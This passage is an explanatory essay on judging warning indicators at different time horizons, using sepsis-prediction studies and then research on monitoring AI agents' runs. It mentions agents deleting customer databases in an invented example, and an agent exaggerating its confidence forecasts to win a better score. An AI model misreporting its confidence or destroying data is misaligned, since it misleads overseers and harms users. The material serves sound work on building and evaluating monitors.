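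Dutta and colleagues also repeated Kamran's test and concluded that accuracy did not drop significantly before treatment. Under the main definition, this holds for scores from before the first blood culture or antibiotic order. But scores from before the first lactate test had an AUROC of only 0.75, compared with 0.89 for all scores before onset. A measure related to positive predictive value rose under the same restriction, so the restriction may have changed which patients were compared as well as how early the scores were. The second version clearly does more than copy doctors' suspicions, but this study doesn't show how much more.

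Even a warning several hours before the formal onset of sepsis may come later than doctors would like. Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, asked 153 clinicians to review descriptions of eight real sepsis cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the formal definition. Only Michigan and Oregon had longer median lead times. The seven-hour figure is a rough guide, because there were only eight cases and clinicians may suspect sepsis sooner when reading a case description than on a busy ward. It still suggests that the formal onset is a poor deadline for a model meant to prompt treatment.

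### Net benefit

Lead time shows whether an alarm comes early enough, but not whether responding to it is worth the trouble. Decision curve analysis, a method introduced in 2006, combines the value of correct alarms and the cost of false ones in a single number called net benefit. *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* gives the formula:

Net benefit = (true positives ÷ n) − (false positives ÷ n) × [p ÷ (1 − p)]

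Here n is the number of patients, true positives are correct alarms and false positives are false alarms. The threshold probability, p, is the lowest risk at which someone would respond. If surgeons operate more extensively on ovarian tumours once the risk reaches 10%, p ÷ (1 − p) is one ninth, so each unnecessary operation cancels out a ninth of the benefit of a necessary one. Doing nothing has a net benefit of zero. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds because people weigh the harms of false alarms and missed cases differently.

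By this formula, an alarm has a positive net benefit only if its positive predictive value is higher than p. Suppose staff in Kamran's study were willing to check 20 patients to find one with sepsis, so that p is 5%. The published figures then imply a net benefit of about 28 per 1,000 patients when all scores count, 7 when only scores from before the patient met the sepsis criteria count, and zero when only scores from before treatment count. A net benefit of zero means that the burden of the checks would equal the value of the cases found.

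Evaluators can count an alarm as a true positive only if it leaves enough time to respond. Alarms that come too late then count as false positives, because responding to them wastes staff effort.

Sometimes a late response still works, but less well. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that reduces the risk of a heart attack by 10% and has a 1% risk of an equally harmful side effect. Doctors should give it only to patients with at least a 10% risk of a heart attack. If the drug were twice as effective, the threshold would be 5%. By the same arithmetic, a delay that halved a treatment's effect would double the risk at which the treatment is worth giving. A late warning therefore has to be more accurate than an early one to be worth acting on.

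### An invented example

Suppose a company uses AI agents to manage 1,000 customer databases, and 50 of the agents will delete important data this month. The company can protect a database by making a full copy, which takes six hours. It is willing to make up to nine unnecessary copies for each necessary one, so p is 10%. An early alarm goes off 24 hours before a deletion, and a late alarm goes off one hour before.

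| | Early alarm | Late alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Deletions with an alarm | 30 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| False alarms | 95 of 950 | 19 of 950 |
| Positive predictive value | 24% | 72% |
| Net benefit per 1,000 databases, six-hour copy | 19 | −7 |
| Net benefit per 1,000 databases, five-minute block | 19 | 46 |

The late alarm is more accurate by every measure, but the company can't finish a copy in the hour of warning it gives. The late alarm's 48 correct warnings therefore save no databases, and the company starts 67 copies for no benefit. The early alarm misses 20 deletions and raises five times as many false alarms, but it saves 30 databases.

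If the company can instead take five minutes to block an agent from deleting anything, the late alarm is far more useful, assuming a block costs as much as a copy. The better alarm depends on the response, so testing the alarms without considering the response would wrongly favor the late one for copying. The example exaggerates the contrast, because a partial copy might save some of the data.

Hospitals face a similar choice. According to TechTarget's *Epic Sepsis Prediction Model Lacks Clinical Decision Support Timeliness*, a study found that Epic's model was more accurate than three simpler scores at higher alarm thresholds, but that its alarms came later. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that the study had used a higher threshold than most of its customers use, and that a lower one would give earlier alarms. A lower threshold does give earlier alarms, but it also produces more false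 ones, so the trade-off remains.

### Acting before the evidence is in

The same problem appears on a larger scale in technology policy, where it is known as the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a society can change it fairly easily but does not yet know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is obvious, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

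Waiting does more harm here than in the hospital examples. Starting antibiotics takes about the same time however long a doctor waits for better evidence, but an established technology takes longer to change as time passes. A policymaker who waits for an accurate warning may therefore need more time to respond than they would have at the start.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a related "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks takes time to collect. Governments that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to harm, while those that act too early may adopt measures that don't work and are hard to remove. Collingridge was mainly concerned that the technology would become entrenched, but a bad policy can become entrenched too, so the dilemma is not simply an argument for acting early.

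Some decisions about AI have a firm deadline. Once developers release an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, they can't recall it. A test that identifies a dangerous ability in the model a week after release may be perfectly accurate, but it comes too late for the developer to withhold the model. The deadline for informing that decision is the release date, even if the first misuse is years away.

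Developers have acted on uncertain warnings before. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A foreword to the same work mentions "if-then" commitments, in which a developer decides in advance what it will do if a test reaches a certain result. Deciding early can shorten the response time, although the developer still needs time to build the safeguards.

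### False alarms and graded responses

The main objection to early warnings is that they bring more false alarms, whose harm can outweigh the benefit. Kamran and colleagues point out that false sepsis alarms can lead to unnecessary antibiotics, draw staff away from patients who need them and teach people to ignore the next alarm. Dutta and colleagues found support for this concern in the second version, which had a net benefit only at low threshold probabilities, where false alarms matter little. Its positive predictive value never rose above 50%, even at very high scores.

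Wong and colleagues calculated that staff would have to respond to between 21 and 35 alarms to find one case of sepsis within the next 12 hours, but only between 4 and 8 to find one at any time in the rest of the stay. The longer horizon had fewer false alarms per case because more cases had time to occur, even though the AUROC was slightly lower. Looking further ahead therefore doesn't always lower the share of alarms that are correct, but the extra correct alarms help only if staff can use a warning without knowing when sepsis will start.

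Defenders of early warning reply that staff can respond to different alarms in different ways. The net benefit formula supports their argument, because an easy and safe response has a low threshold probability. Vickers and colleagues note that a threshold of 2% or 3% would be too low for a prostate biopsy, which is painful and can cause sepsis, but might be reasonable for a skin biopsy. This also casts doubt on any fixed standard for alarms. Kamran and colleagues cite a positive predictive value of 60% as a reasonable target, but a much lower value would justify taking a patient's temperature again.

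Wong and colleagues suggest adding patients to a watch list or having a nurse screen them at the bedside. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 40 of 1,000 alarms are correct and that a nurse's check identifies 80% of the true cases and rules out 90% of the others. The check leaves 32 true cases and 96 false ones. The positive predictive value rises from 4% to 25%, and doctors assess 128 patients instead of 1,000. However, the check misses eight true cases and takes nurses time.

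Treatment can also depend on the level of risk. *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* used two models to sort 34,087 patients by how likely they were to have sepsis and to go into shock. About 40% had only possible sepsis. Very few of them went on to develop it, and the timing of antibiotics made little difference to their outcomes. Doctors could probably wait for more evidence before giving these patients antibiotics, which would reduce the harm from a false alarm without ignoring the warning.

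The company with the 1,000 databases could use both alarms, making a copy after the early one and blocking deletions after the late one. A company could also log an agent's actions more closely on weak evidence but stop the agent only on strong evidence, because stopping it might end a run that would have succeeded.

Graded responses answer the objection well when there is an easy first step that leads to effective action. The sepsis research offers little proof that the first step has this effect. Kamran and colleagues cite a study in which the first Epic model did not lead to earlier antibiotics. Dutta and colleagues found only one study that suggested Epic's alarms improved outcomes. In that study, the odds of death from sepsis were 44% lower after the alarms were introduced. But it compared patients before and after the change and identified sepsis from billing codes, so greater awareness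 and more diagnoses of mild cases could explain the improvement.

Each extra step also uses some of the lead time. At Emory, half of the correct alarms came less than 1.9 hours before sepsis began. A nurse who checked the watch list once per shift would often reach those patients too late.

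## The case for reporting accuracy at every horizon

Zhidilyaev and colleagues found very different AUROCs for APACHE II in their three windows before death. If a hospital published only one of these AUROCs, the figure would be accurate, but readers' opinion of APACHE II would depend on which window the hospital chose.

An indicator's accuracy depends on when someone takes the score and how far ahead they look. The third way to judge an indicator is to publish its accuracy for every combination of the two that the data allow. Reporting a single horizon doesn't show how accuracy changes, and a developer who is free to choose the horizon can choose the one that makes the indicator look best.

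### Who counts as a case

To calculate an ordinary AUROC, researchers class each patient as either a case or a non-case. But a patient can be a non-case on Monday and a case on Friday, so researchers need a rule for classing patients at any given time. *Time-dependent ROC curve analysis in medical research* (Kamarudin, Cox and Kolamunnage-Dona, 2017) reviews three such rules. In the formulas below, X is a patient's score, T is the time of that patient's event, P is a probability and the vertical bar means "given that". Patient i is the case and patient j is the non-case.

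Cumulative/dynamic AUROC at time t = P(Xᵢ > Xⱼ | Tᵢ ≤ t, Tⱼ > t)

Everyone who has had the event by time t is a case, and everyone still event-free is a non-case.

Incident/dynamic AUROC at time t = P(Xᵢ > Xⱼ | Tᵢ = t, Tⱼ > t)

Only people who have the event at time t are cases. Those who had it earlier drop out of the comparison.

Incident/static AUROC at time t = P(Xᵢ > Xⱼ | Tᵢ = t, Tⱼ > t*)

The cases are the same, but the non-cases must stay event-free until a fixed later date, t*. Breast cancer researchers typically set t* at two years after screening, assuming that a cancer present at screening would have become apparent by then.

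All three formulas can use a score from the start of the study. Landmark analysis adds the other time. Researchers pick a moment s, the landmark time, keep everyone who is still event-free, and follow them over a horizon w:

AUROC at landmark time s over horizon w = P(Xᵢ(s) > Xⱼ(s) | s < Tᵢ ≤ s + w, Tⱼ > s + w)

Here X(s) is the score at time s. This is a cumulative/dynamic AUROC with a new starting point.

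Six invented patients show how much the rule matters.

| Patient | Score on admission | Score on day 7 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | – | Died on day 2 |
| B | 24 | – | Died on day 5 |
| C | 14 | 19 | Died on day 10 |
| D | 18 | 20 | Died on day 20 |
| E | 16 | 13 | Alive on day 30 |
| F | 12 | 10 | Alive on day 30 |

| Measure | Cases | Non-cases | Pairs in the right order | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
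| Cumulative/dynamic, day 10, admission score | A, B, C | D, E, F | 7 of 9 | 0.78 |
| Incident/dynamic, day 10, admission score | C | D, E, F | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |
| Incident/static, day 10, non-cases alive on day 30, admission score | C | E, F | 1 of 2 | 0.50 |
| Landmark day 7, next 7 days, day-7 score | C | D, E, F | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |
| Landmark day 7, next 14 days, day-7 score | C, D | E, F | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |

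The first two rows use the same admission scores and the same day, but one AUROC is well above chance and the other is below it. The cumulative figure is high because of patients A and B, who died days earlier. The last two rows show that a longer horizon can also raise the AUROC. Patient D looked sicker than C on day 7 but died later, so D lowers the AUROC over seven days and raises it over fourteen.

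### The same gap in real data

Kamarudin and colleagues applied the definitions to a trial of patients with primary biliary cirrhosis, a liver disease. They used a score that combined age, swelling and three blood measurements. Using only the score from the start of the trial, they found a cumulative/dynamic AUROC of about 0.92 for year 1 and about 0.87 for year 10. The incident/dynamic AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.69 over the same period, and the incident/static AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.70.

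A reader who saw only the cumulative figures would conclude that the score stayed accurate for a decade. Blanche, Latouche and Viallon (2012) explain in *Time-dependent AUC with right-censored data* that these figures can mislead because the cumulative definition does not separate early events from late ones. The cases at year 10 still include patients who died in the first year, who were the easiest to identify.

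The patients had repeated check-ups, so Kamarudin and colleagues could also vary the age of the score. The table gives their incident/static AUROCs.

| Score used | Death at year 1 | Death at year 5 | Death at year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest before year 1 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Latest before year 5 | – | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| Latest before year 10 | – | – | 0.77 |

Replacing a first-year score with one from just before year 5 raised the AUROC for deaths at year 5 from 0.87 to 0.96, but made no difference for deaths at year 10. The three figures on the diagonal all use the latest available score, yet the one for year 10 is much lower than the other two. Being close to the event did not guarantee high accuracy, and no single cell would have shown this.

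The right definition of AUROC depends on the decision. *A comparison of landmark methods and time-dependent ROC methods* (Bansal and Heagerty, 2019) recommends the cumulative/dynamic AUROC for a choice made once, such as who should have intensive cancer screening over the next five years, and the incident/dynamic AUROC for a choice that comes up repeatedly, such as which patient should get the next donor organ. Blanche and colleagues caution that either AUROC can rise or fall over time because the group of non-cases changes. Using a static group of non-cases avoids this, but researchers have to follow people long enough to identify them.

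### Choosing the flattering year

Bansal and Heagerty also show how easily the choice of time can change which indicator looks best. They compared eight measurements taken from 775 people with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, at the start of a treatment trial. At several landmark times, they calculated how well each measurement predicted death over the following year.

| Measurement | From year 1 | From year 3 | From year 5 |
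|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-2-microglobulin (a blood protein) | 0.64 (1st of 8) | 0.62 (2nd) | 0.50 (4th) |
| Platelet count | 0.59 (3rd) | 0.65 (1st) | 0.45 (8th) |
| Calcium | 0.54 (7th) | 0.48 (8th) | 0.61 (1st) |

A company selling any of these three tests could find a year in which its product came first. Some of the variation between years is probably noise. The confidence interval for calcium from year 5 ran from 0.51 to 0.71. When Bansal and Heagerty used an incident/dynamic method, which smooths over neighbouring times, calcium's AUROC at year 5 was 0.50, and it ranked sixth. But noise makes selective reporting worse, because someone who picks the best result from all the years will sometimes pick one that was due to luck. Publishing the results for every year lets readers see that calcium did badly in the others.

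Accuracy also depends on how often anyone checks the indicator. In *Discrimination performance in illness-death models with interval-censored disease data*, Spreafico, Rueten-Budde and colleagues (2026) simulated cancer patients whose tumours might spread, and used the spread as a yes-or-no sign of approaching death. For such a sign, the AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the shares of cases and non-cases who have it. The true AUROC was 0.71 for deaths at year 1, a difference of 42 percentage points, but 0.59 for deaths over the five years after that, a difference of 18 points, because the cancer had not yet spread in many patients who would die.

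In the simulation, doctors could discover the spread only at scheduled check-ups. With a standard method of analysis, check-ups every three months made the year-1 AUROC 0.04 too low. Yearly check-ups made it 0.21 too low, reducing it to 0.50, which is no better than chance. The five-year AUROC barely changed. A method that allowed for the gaps between check-ups came within 0.01 of the true value, although the simulated data fitted its assumptions exactly. An indicator can therefore look useless at short horizons only because check-ups are too infrequent.

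### One sepsis model judged three ways

Researchers at the Charité hospital in Berlin tested how much the evaluation method alone can change a result. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) covers 40,132 intensive-care admissions, 4,134 (10.3%) of them with sepsis. The researchers had trained a neural network on American patients to estimate, every hour, the risk that sepsis would begin within six hours. They ran it on the Berlin records without retraining and evaluated its predictions in three ways.

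Suppose a patient develops sepsis 30 hours after admission. Fixed-horizon evaluation with a six-hour horizon uses only the score from hour 24. Peak-score evaluation uses the highest score from any hour before onset. Continuous evaluation uses every hourly score, counting those from hours 24 to 29 as positive and the earlier ones as negative.

In Berlin, the six-hour AUROC was 0.67 with continuous evaluation and 0.61 with a fixed horizon. Peak-score evaluation gave a result similar to continuous evaluation. On American patients kept out of the training data, the continuous AUROC was 0.84, the fixed-horizon figure was slightly higher, and the peak-score figure was lower. Because the methods ranked differently in the two sets of patients, a reader can't convert a result from one method to another by adding or subtracting a standard amount.

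Labelling errors may explain part of the drop from 0.84 to 0.67. The Berlin records had no bacterial culture results, so the researchers inferred infection from at least three days of antibiotics, which probably mislabelled some patients.

Fixed-horizon evaluation counts back from the event, so it relies on an onset time that nobody knows in advance. It also needs a time to count back from for patients who never develop sepsis. One option is the end of their records, which is either discharge or the seventh day. The other is to match each of them at random with a sepsis patient and use the same number of hours after admission as that patient's onset, provided the records of the patient without sepsis extend that far.

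On the American data, matching the end points in this way lowered the fixed-horizon AUROC by 0.14 and the continuous AUROC by 0.06. Patients are usually stable just before they go home, so those hours are easy to classify as low-risk, and matching removes them. On the Berlin data, matching had little effect on either figure.

Peak scores moved in the opposite direction, rising by 0.04 on the American data and 0.08 in Berlin. A patient who stays longer has more hourly scores, and the highest of 100 scores tends to exceed the highest of 30 by chance alone. Without matching, patients who did not develop sepsis had longer records and therefore misleadingly high peaks.

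The researchers then varied the horizon from one hour to 100. On the American data, the AUROC at one hour was 0.87 with continuous evaluation and 0.92 with a fixed horizon. The Berlin figures also rose as the horizon shortened, with a few exceptions. This happened even though the network was trained to predict sepsis within six hours, probably because the signs of sepsis are strongest just before it begins.

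The researchers doubt that sepsis warnings more than 12 hours ahead have much clinical value, and nobody would treat a patient 100 hours early. They included the long horizons to check what the model had learned. If a model detects approaching sepsis, its AUROC should fall towards 0.5 at long range, as it did in Berlin. On the American data it stayed well above 0.5, which suggests that the model had partly learned to recognise generally sick patients or the habits of the hospital. The researchers could not have seen this from the six-hour figure alone.

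The long-range figures are not directly comparable with the short-range ones, though. Each point on the curve includes only patients whose stay was at least as long as the horizon, so the two ends of the curve describe different groups of patients. More hours also count as positive at a longer horizon, which raises the base rate. This tends to raise the positive predictive value even if the model is no better, so the researchers also reported that value divided by the base rate.

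They estimated how many alarms staff would receive if the threshold were low enough to catch 80% of cases at a six-hour horizon.

| Patients | Alarms per hour, sepsis | Alarms per hour, no sepsis | With a four-hour pause after each alarm, sepsis | With a four-hour pause, no sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Berlin | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

The researchers call these rates plausible for intensive care but note that only a trial could show whether staff would accept them. That seems optimistic for Berlin, where a patient without sepsis would set off about 13 alarms a day, or three with the pause. An AUROC of 0.67 is little guide to that burden, so a report that covers every horizon should also include alarm rates.

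Calculating accuracy at additional horizons takes almost no extra work, because the model's predictions stay the same and the evaluator only changes which hours count as positive. A developer therefore can't cite the workload as a reason for reporting only one horizon.

### Probabilities at every step

Even a complete set of AUROCs measures only how well the estimates rank runs by risk. If a company hands an AI agent's task to a person whenever the agent's estimated chance of success drops below 60%, the estimates also have to be realistic. An agent that always reports at least 90% will never trigger the handover, however well its estimates separate good runs from bad ones.

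One remedy is to report prediction error beside each AUROC. *Dynamic Predictions with Time-Dependent Covariates in Survival Analysis* (Rizopoulos, Murawska and colleagues, 2013) does this for heart-valve patients. Its error measure can be the squared difference between the predicted probability of surviving to a later date and the outcome (1 for survival, 0 for death), averaged over patients. Like the landmark AUROC, this measure depends on when the doctor makes the prediction and how far ahead the prediction extends.

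*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) proposes scoring an AI agent's run by the probability estimate at every step. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probability. One example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where lower is better. If a task has a 70% chance of success, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while a forecast of 0.9 has an expected score of 0.25.

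A run produces a series of forecasts, which researchers often reduce to a single number before scoring. Raghu and colleagues show that this can reward dishonesty. In their example, a run has two steps. The chance of success is 0.5 at the first step and either 0.7 or 0.3 at the second. If the evaluator averages the two forecasts, an honest agent gets 0.6 in the good case, although the true chance is now 0.7. An agent that exaggerates its second forecast to 0.9 gets an average of 0.7 and a better Brier score. If the evaluator uses only the last forecast, the agent can report anything at the first step without penalty.

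Their alternative scores each forecast separately and then adds the results:

Trajectory score = w₁S(F₁, Y) + w₂S(F₂, Y) + … + w_T S(F_T, Y)

F is the forecast at each step, from the first to the last (T). Y is 1 if the run eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. S is any strictly proper scoring rule, and the weights w are positive numbers the evaluator fixes beforehand. The standard weights decline steadily and in a four-step run are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. An honest forecast gives the best expected score at each step, and every weight is positive, so the agent can't gain by distorting any forecast. In the two-step example, with weights of two thirds and one third and the Brier score as S, honest forecasts score 0.237 and exaggerated ones 0.250, where lower is better.

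Good calibration on its own would not be enough either. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of success on half of its tasks and an 80% chance on the other half. If it reports 50% every time, it will pass a simple calibration test because its forecasts are right on average, but they don't distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. A proper score penalises this failure as well as poor calibration.

Raghu and colleagues studied 201 runs of Tau2-Bench, a set of tasks for conversational agents. The model, Gemma 4 31B, nearly always stated a confidence of 90%, 95% or 100%. The researchers adjusted these figures to fit the success rates observed in other runs. The adjustment changed the AUROC, which measures how well the forecasts rank successes above failures, by only 0.01, but it improved the trajectory score by 5.67 on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, a forecast that gives 50% to what happens scores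 −0.69, and one that gives it 1% scores −4.6.

The size of the improvement partly reflects the logarithmic rule, which sets no limit on the penalty for being certain and wrong. The adjusted forecasts were also only 0.008 better than reporting the average success rate for every run. The AUROC stayed almost the same, as it should have, because the adjustment didn't make the agent's forecasts more informative. Both measures were needed to show that it had only corrected the agent's overconfidence.

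Evaluation over time is harder because many runs never finish. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, 145 of the 308 analysed runs reached the step limit with no known outcome. These runs averaged 30 steps, against about 10 for finished runs, so their tasks were probably harder. But the agent's average confidence was almost the same in both groups. An evaluator who counted only finished runs would leave out the cases where the agent was most likely to be overconfident.

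When Raghu and colleagues counted the unfinished runs as failures, the average score rose from −0.816 to −0.657. Assuming failure automatically makes low forecasts look good, so the higher score does not mean that the forecasts improved. A more exact version of the score uses the estimated chance that each unfinished run would have succeeded. Both versions assume that runs stop for reasons unrelated to how they were going, such as a fixed step limit. The assumption fails if a monitor stops runs that look likely to go wrong, as many monitors are designed to do.

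The trajectory score covers every step at which the agent makes a forecast, but it scores only forecasts of the final outcome, not forecasts of failure within the next five steps, for example. It also adds the scores from all steps together, so an agent that is badly wrong early can have the same total as one that is badly wrong late. Someone who wants to know when the forecasts become reliable would also need the score for each step.

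### Building time into one number

A time-weighted utility score is a compromise between reporting accuracy at a single horizon and reporting it at every horizon. The evaluator decides in advance how many points an alarm gains or loses at each distance from the event, then adds them up. The best-known example is the score used in the 2019 PhysioNet challenge, a public competition to predict sepsis that Reyna, Josef and colleagues (2020) describe in *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data*. According to *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, the score covered the whole stay in intensive care, rewarding early detection and penalising late alarms, false alarms and alarms that came far too early.

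Such a score is useful for a competition, which has to produce a winner. It also discourages entrants from concentrating on the last hour before onset, when prediction is easiest. But the winner depends on the weights. Suppose one model warns of 40 of 100 sepsis cases six hours ahead, another warns of 80 only one hour ahead, and both raise the same number of false alarms. If a one-hour warning is worth a quarter as much as a six-hour one, the early model wins by 40 points to 20. If it is worth three quarters as much, the late model wins by 60 to 40. A hospital with a fast response team and one with a slow laboratory could reasonably choose different weights.

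Models can also reach the same total in different ways. *Exploring a global interpretation mechanism for deep learning networks when predicting sepsis* lists the average utilities of the top five PhysioNet entries, which ranged from 0.4025 to 0.426. Two of them scored exactly 0.4025, but their alarms may have come at different times. A good utility score in one setting also does not guarantee a good score in another. One team's model scored 0.522 on public data from two hospitals and 0.364 at a third hospital whose data the team had not seen.

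### Finding the right point on the curve

A hospital has to decide whether to buy a model, where to set the alarm and what staff should do when it goes off. A table of 20 AUROCs doesn't settle any of those decisions, and it may make them harder if one model is better two hours before the event and another is better at twelve.

People who favour full reporting can answer that readers should supply the response time themselves. Rizopoulos and colleagues recommend choosing a horizon within which a doctor can do something to improve the patient's chances. A hospital knows how long its own response takes, but a developer who sells a model to hundreds of hospitals doesn't know this for each one. If one model is more accurate two hours ahead and another is more accurate twelve hours ahead, a single published figure would mislead some of those hospitals.

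An accuracy figure for predicting sepsis "within 12 hours" counts cases that begin ten minutes after the alarm. Suppose 10% of a model's alarms precede sepsis within 12 hours, and 4% precede it within two hours. A hospital that needs two hours to respond can subtract to find that only 6% of alarms will be both correct and early enough. It can't do the same with AUROCs, because the cases and non-cases change with the horizon. For reporting at every horizon to be useful, developers therefore need to publish sensitivity, positive predictive value and the base rate at each one. The hospital still has to weigh correct alarms against false ones, for example by calculating net benefit.

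Readers should also settle on their response time before they look at the results. Otherwise a buyer who already likes a product can search the table for a good figure, just as a seller could.

Rare events limit how finely accuracy can be broken down by horizon, because every extra horizon or landmark time divides the same events into smaller groups. The Russian APACHE II study, for example, had only 14 cases in its middle window. With so few, it is better to report two or three wide bands, chosen to match users' likely response times, than a detailed curve whose peaks and dips are mostly chance.

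## When warnings about a running AI agent become accurate

Researchers can give an AI agent the same task ten times, record every step and count the failures. They can't repeat a patient's hospital stay, so they may have only a dozen deaths to study at a given horizon. Because agents produce far more data, they are a good test of whether indicators become accurate only near the event. In most of this research, the event is a failed run.

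### Stated confidence during a search

*Last Step Matters* tested five models, ranging from 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, on research questions that take many searches to answer. The questions came from BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, which ask for facts that are hard to find online, and from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. Each model attempted all 646 questions eight times, with up to 80 searches and page visits per run. At every step, the model stated its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers also calculated four measures of uncertainty from the probabilities the model assigned to the text it was writing.

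They then measured how well each indicator separated failed runs from successful ones at every tenth of the run. No indicator had a mean AUROC above 0.60 halfway through, and all were still below 0.70 at 90% of the run. On completion, the AUROC for stated confidence jumped to 0.85.

An alarm based on these scores would have been nearly useless halfway through a run. When set to go off at any confidence below 90, it caught 96% of the failing runs, but only 64% of the runs it flagged failed. Flagging every run would have done almost as well, since 62% of all runs failed. At the end of the run, the same alarm caught 76% of failures, and 88% of the runs it flagged had failed.

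Simple fixes didn't help much. Using the lowest confidence so far, instead of the latest, raised the AUROC at the halfway point from 0.60 to 0.62. Statistical models that combined all five indicators did no better than stated confidence alone.

The prompt's wording could have caused some of the low accuracy early in the run. During the run, the researchers asked how likely the next action was to find relevant information, and an agent can be right about that and still give a wrong answer. They therefore tried two other prompts about the final answer. Accuracy again stayed low until late in the run, although they checked this with only one model on two of the benchmarks.

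In a small additional test, GLM-5.1 acted as an outside monitor for another model, GLM-4.7. It read GLM-4.7's BrowseComp runs up to a given point and looked for patterns such as repeated failed searches.

| Share of run completed | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of outside monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 30% | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.77 |
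| 100% | 0.93 | 0.81 |

The outside monitor was more accurate than the agent's stated confidence at every point until the end, when stated confidence became more accurate. An evaluator who compared the two only at the end, when both are most accurate, would choose stated confidence, even though the monitor is the better indicator for every earlier decision.

The high figure on completion also measures detection rather than prediction, because the agent has already written its answer. A warning at that point can still be useful if nobody has acted on the answer yet.

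### Path switching

*Last Step Matters* attributes the weak early signals to path switching, when an agent abandons one line of search for another. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, with a confidence of 70 and then 65. Its confidence fell to 60 when it switched to headmasters of Nobel laureates, and to 55 when it combined the clues. That search led to the right person, Francis L. Bartels, and confidence rose to 95. A monitor that stopped the run at its lowest confidence would have stopped it just before the agent found the answer.

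The researchers detected switches by searching for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". They found at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run, and in 37% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam. The true figures are probably higher, because the search found only about three quarters of the switches that people identified when they labelled 200 runs by hand. Almost everything the search did find was a real switch.

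Confidence became more informative after the last switch. For GLM-4.7 on BrowseComp, the AUROC of confidence rose from 0.49 just before the last switch to 0.74 five steps after it on hard questions, from 0.54 to 0.82 on medium ones, and from 0.57 to 0.77 on easy ones. The increase within each group suggests that difficulty alone doesn't explain the pattern. But later steps are also closer to the end of the run, so some of the increase may come from having more information. Monitoring also can't be timed to start after the last switch, because nobody knows during the run whether another will follow.

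Results differed for three models on TerminalBench, a set of 89 coding tasks that agents complete by typing commands into a computer. Halfway through, the AUROC of stated confidence was between 0.66 and 0.78, compared with 0.79 to 0.87 on completion. Only half of the runs contained a detected switch. The researchers suggest that this is because searching the web changes nothing, while a command can alter files and limit what the agent can do next. If they are right, early warnings may be more accurate for agents that can do lasting damage, where people most need them.

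### Restarting or interrupting

If confidence is informative only at the end, it may be better to let an agent finish and then decide whether to try again. *Last Step Matters* compared two existing methods that use confidence at different times. AUQ checks it at every step and makes the agent reflect and form a new plan whenever it falls below 80. BrowseConf-Neg checks it only once the agent has given its final answer. If it is below 90, the agent restarts the task with a note that its previous answer was probably wrong, for up to ten attempts in total.

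Restarting gave more correct answers on all three benchmarks with both models tested. The number of steps was similar, including those spent on reflection and repeated attempts.

This supports judging the indicator at the end for this kind of task, but timing is not the only difference between the two methods. They also use different thresholds and give the agent different instructions, and only the restarted agent is told that a particular answer is probably wrong. A fairer test of timing would apply the same response at different points in a run.

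Restarting also works only if the failed run did no harm. If an agent deletes a customer database, trying the task again won't restore it, so a confidence score after the last step would come too late.

### Hard tasks and failing runs

A monitor can also appear to recognise failing runs when it has only learned to recognise hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two programming tasks from the web framework Django. An agent attempted each task ten times, succeeding nine times on the first task and once on the second.

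Suppose a predictor gives every attempt its task's failure rate, 0.1 for the easy task and 0.9 for the hard one, regardless of what happens during the run. The ten failures and ten successes form 100 pairs of one failure and one success. In 81 pairs, the failure is from the hard task and the success from the easy one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In 18 pairs, both runs are from the same task, so their scores are tied, and each tie counts as half. The last pair is ranked in the wrong order. The AUROC is therefore (81 + 9) ÷ 100, or 0.90, even though the scores can't distinguish the attempts that will fail from the others at the same task.

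Pooled AUROC compares all failures with all successes, whichever tasks they came from. Within-task AUROC compares only failures and successes of the same model on the same task. The two are related as follows:

Pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × cross-task AUROC

Here w is the share of pairs in which both runs have the same task and model. Cross-task AUROC covers the remaining pairs, which may differ in task, model or both. In the Django example, w is 0.18, the within-task AUROC is 0.50 and the cross-task AUROC is 81 ÷ 82, or 0.99. The formula again gives 0.90.

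In large collections of runs, w, the weight of same-task comparisons in pooled AUROC, is close to zero because each run shares its task with only a few others. It was at most 0.07% in the collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied. A monitor's pooled AUROC would therefore be almost the same whether it was perfect or useless at comparing attempts at the same task.

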